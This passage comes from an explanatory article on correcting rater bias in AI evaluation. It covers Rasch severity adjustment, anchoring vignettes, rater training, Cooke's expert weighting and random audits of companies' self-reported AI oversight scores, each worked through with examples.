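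The correction can also change which AI model ranks highest. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that 15 people had given to summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models of different sizes and training. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After adjustment for rater severity and for raters who kept to the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its scores from harsh raters.

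This evidence is weaker than it looks. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their work a proof of concept, fitted the equation separately for each source because they could not estimate a version that covered all the sources together. Each analysis sets its own zero point, so the results are comparable only if something ties the 19 scales together.

A single severity value per rater can also be too crude. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine AI models on a scale that human raters had set, and all nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person. But the size of the gap depended on the question. The models were especially quick to apply the label "hate speech", but generally slower to report dehumanisation, violence or calls for genocide than their overall severity predicted. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what one severity value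 per model would predict. Similarly, a developer might rate security generously and usability strictly. An analyst can add a term for each combination of rater and question, but estimating these terms takes many more ratings than a panel of three usually produces.

Standard versions of the model also assume that each rater is equally severe with everything they rate and does not change while working through a batch. The standard correction therefore does not remove a maker's favouritism towards its own product. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a version without those assumptions.

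### Anchoring vignettes

When each organisation rates only itself, an evaluator can make the ratings easier to compare by also asking every organisation to rate the same invented cases. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed this method, known as anchoring vignettes, for surveys in different countries. They cite a comparison of Indian states by the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live the longest but report the most illness, so their answers alone would rank Kerala as the least healthy state. People in Bihar, where medical care is poor, report among the least illness.

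In one of King and colleagues' examples, respondents rate how much say they have in getting the government to deal with issues they care about, on a five-point scale from none to unlimited. They then rate five fictional people on the same scale, in random order. All five lack clean drinking water. At one end, Alison and her neighbours back an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. At the other, Moses cannot vote and believes that nobody in government cares. Since Alison's situation is the same for every respondent, differences in how people rate her show differences in how they use the scale.

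The simplest correction replaces each respondent's self-rating with its position among their ratings of the vignettes. For example, two AI companies might rate human oversight of their own systems, and of two fictional systems, P and Q, from 1 to 5. Staff can stop System P but have had no training. Trained staff review every decision System Q makes and can overrule it.

| | System P | System Q | Own system | Position |
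|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Between P and Q |
| Company 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Level with Q |

Company 1 gave itself the higher score, but Company 2 ranks higher by its position among the vignettes.

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the fictional characters in the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the quality, apart from random error. King and colleagues explain how each could fail. Response consistency would fail if people who feel inferior to the characters demanded more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence would fail if some people took a vignette to be about influence through elections and others about personal connections.

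Tests of these assumptions have had mixed results. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* compared vignettes and self-ratings with objective measures of mobility and cognition among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Neither assumption held between countries, which is where researchers most need the method. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, mostly in Africa, but not others. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, also report that the assumptions often fail. They tested replacing the text with pictures, partly because reading several descriptions takes respondents time.

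In *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, vignettes made refugees' answers more comparable even though about 30% of the data had vignettes in the wrong order. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* cites research that vignettes describing general health are less likely to break the method's assumptions than those describing particular diseases.

Companies have a motive to inflate their scores that most survey respondents lack. A company that rates the fictional systems honestly and adds a point to its own score keeps the extra point after correction. A company that understands the method can gain more by marking the fictional systems down. If Company 1 had given System Q a 3, its own 4 would have put it above Q. Vignettes are therefore better suited to confidential exercises, or to finding out whether companies read the scale differently,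 than to deciding who gets a contract. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses them to identify countries whose respondents use a scale differently from respondents elsewhere.

### Training and pilot rounds

An organiser can also try to reduce differences between raters before scoring starts. Raters typically discuss the rubric, score some practice cases, compare their reasons and then score the real cases alone. A pilot round can expose ambiguous questions, but only among those it covers. The SINTEF researchers piloted one of ALTAI's seven requirements, and their scores on another later differed by three points.

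In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three experienced raters scored AI-written summaries of opinions about 50 products, with 14 summaries per product and seven qualities per summary. They then discussed every case in which their ratings were at least two points apart, until the gap was one point or less. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86. A rise was almost guaranteed, because the procedure required the raters to move closer on those same ratings. Closer agreement on new summaries that they scored alone would be needed to show that discussion had made them better calibrated.

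Pressure to agree can make scores less informative. Linacre's article on judges and fairness describes panels in which large disagreements create extra work and may lead to a judge losing their place, so judges learn to avoid extreme scores when in doubt. The judges then appear to agree very well, but a pair of severe judges and a pair of lenient ones can each agree perfectly and still give similar performances different scores.

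Well-trained raters can still differ in severity, as they did on the tissue-sample exam, but in other settings they come very close. On Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, the average scores of the two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of 11 AI models were spread over 15% to 33% of it. The spread across 11 raters tends to be wider than the gap between two, but on a measure that allows for this, the models still varied at least seven times as much. There was no untrained human group, so it's unclear how much of the humans' closeness came from training. Spring Health's clinicians also agreed far more after better training, but their rubric had changed at the same time.

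Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that large testing companies have big pools of experienced raters, many of whom do the job for years. AI developers often hire raters through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, so one unusual rater can have more influence on the results. To measure the effect of training, a developer could train a random half of its raters and have both halves score the same new cases, including some with known answers.

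### Lenient or better informed?

No calculation from the ratings alone can show whether a rater who scores higher is lenient or better informed, because the numbers would be the same either way. In the four-system example, the developer scored 1.00 above the overall average. The developer may have been lenient, or may have read test reports that the user and the expert had never seen, in which case 5, 4, 4 and 3 might be the accurate scores. The correction would then lower the only accurate scores by a point each.

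The Rasch equation has the same limit. If every system's quality *B* and every rater's severity *C* rise by 1, the difference *B* − *C* stays the same, and so does the predicted probability of every score. Analysts work around this with a convention. In Winsteps' tutorial for its Rasch software, the average judge has a severity of 0 logits, so a panel of ten very lenient developers would also have an average severity of 0.

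Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine AI models flagged more hateful content than the median person, which may mean that the models are oversensitive or that people miss some of it. Choosing humans to set the scale is a decision about whose standard counts. To find out which explanation is right, an evaluator needs information from outside the ratings, such as questions with known answers or an audit.

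### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will. For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The true value should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% and below the high one 95%. The experts also give estimates for the questions the organiser wants answered.

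The calibration score measures how closely an expert's results match those percentages. In this invented example, two experts have answered 20 seed questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Above the high estimate | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Calibration score** | | **1** | **0.006** |

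Expert 2 was overconfident, because 8 of the 20 true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2. The score of 0.006 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 0.6% of the time.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores. If Expert 2's narrower ranges had twice the information score of Expert 1's, the weights would be in the ratio 1 to 0.012, and Expert 2 would have about 1% of the influence.

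In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the real questions about future ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) says seed questions should preferably be about events that have not happened yet, and that more questions give better estimates of an expert's skill. An AI evaluator could ask each rater to estimate, with a range, how many of 1,000 test conversations will contain a wrong medicine dose, run the test, and give more weight to the raters whose estimates were closest and whose ranges reflected their actual uncertainty.

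Some evidence supports Cooke's method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers scored better than students on both calibration and information when the questions were technical, so the scores reflected real expertise. The same paper criticizes studies that compared Cooke's weights with equal weights for judging the combined answers by the same formula (calibration times information) and the same seed questions that had produced Cooke's weights. A fairer test would set the weights with half the questions and judge the results on the other half.

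*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) summarises other criticisms. The weights can change with the choice of seed questions, and the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, so experts may sometimes score better by reporting something other than what they believe. The paper adds a problem with related questions. Suppose 6 of the 20 seed questions concern error rates in a week when a server fault affected every system. An expert who did not foresee the fault might be too low on all six. That one event would reduce the calibration score to about 0.0006, even if the other 14 answers were spread 1, 6, 6 and 1.

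*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's method on panels of language models. Its weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable members, although they were not best on every measure. The main benefit came from weighting each model by subject, since a model can be reliable in one field and poor in another. The weights could also distinguish between two models that were right equally often but gave different probabilities to the correct answer.

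The method has two further limits for stakeholder ratings. A developer may answer every seed question honestly and still slant its answers about its own product. And some questions have no known answer to test anyone against. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that rating criteria often allow several reasonable interpretations, so more than one score can be correct. For example, weighting the psychiatrists by accuracy would not settle whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI.

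### Auditing a random sample

A regulator that cannot audit every company can audit a few and use them to estimate how much the rest overstate. Suppose 300 companies rate their own oversight of AI from 0 to 4, with an average of 3.1. The regulator picks ten at random after the answers are in, and auditors score them on the same rubric:

| Self-rating minus audit score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
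| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |

The average overstatement is (4 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 0.8 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.79, so the standard error is 0.79 / √10 = 0.25. With ten companies, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from about 0.2 to 1.4 points. The corrected average for all 300 companies is 3.1 − 0.8 = 2.3, with a range of about 1.7 to 2.9. Auditing 40 companies would reduce the margin of error for the overstatement from about 0.56 to 0.25 points.

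The estimate is much less accurate for any one company. If the regulator subtracted 0.8 from every self-rating, the four accurate companies in the sample would end up 0.8 too low, and the two worst exaggerators would still be 1.2 too high. The ranking would not change. The regulator can use the correction to report on an industry, but it has to audit a company before penalising it.

Sunkavalli tested such a correction on AI models' essay scores, which had a typical error of 191 points on the 1,000-point scale, measured against human scores. Sunkavalli estimated each model's average gap from a sample of essays and subtracted it from the model's scores for other essays. A sample of 10 essays cut the error to 167 points, 30 essays to 162 and 100 essays to 160. Most of the possible gain therefore came from the first 10 essays. Most of the error remained because it varied from essay to essay.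 With a pass mark of 600, one severe model wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

Corrections also go out of date. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with a model's old and new versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts in severity between versions, but that detecting the smallest shift would take about 100 essays. A regulator would likewise need a new sample after rewriting its questionnaire, or once companies had learned how often it audits.

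The regulator must audit a random sample of companies. If it audits only those it already suspects, it will overestimate how much companies overstate their ratings on average, and if it audits volunteers, it will probably underestimate this.

The audit must also be more accurate than the self-ratings. The two reviews of the same New York employers differed so much that an estimate of those employers' honesty would have depended on who did the checking. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) describes a similar problem with AI models that label data. Researchers often correct the models' labels to match a small set of human labels, but errors in the human labels can move the results toward the wrong answer. Auditing more companies does not help if all the auditors make the same mistake, such as trusting documents that the companies selected.
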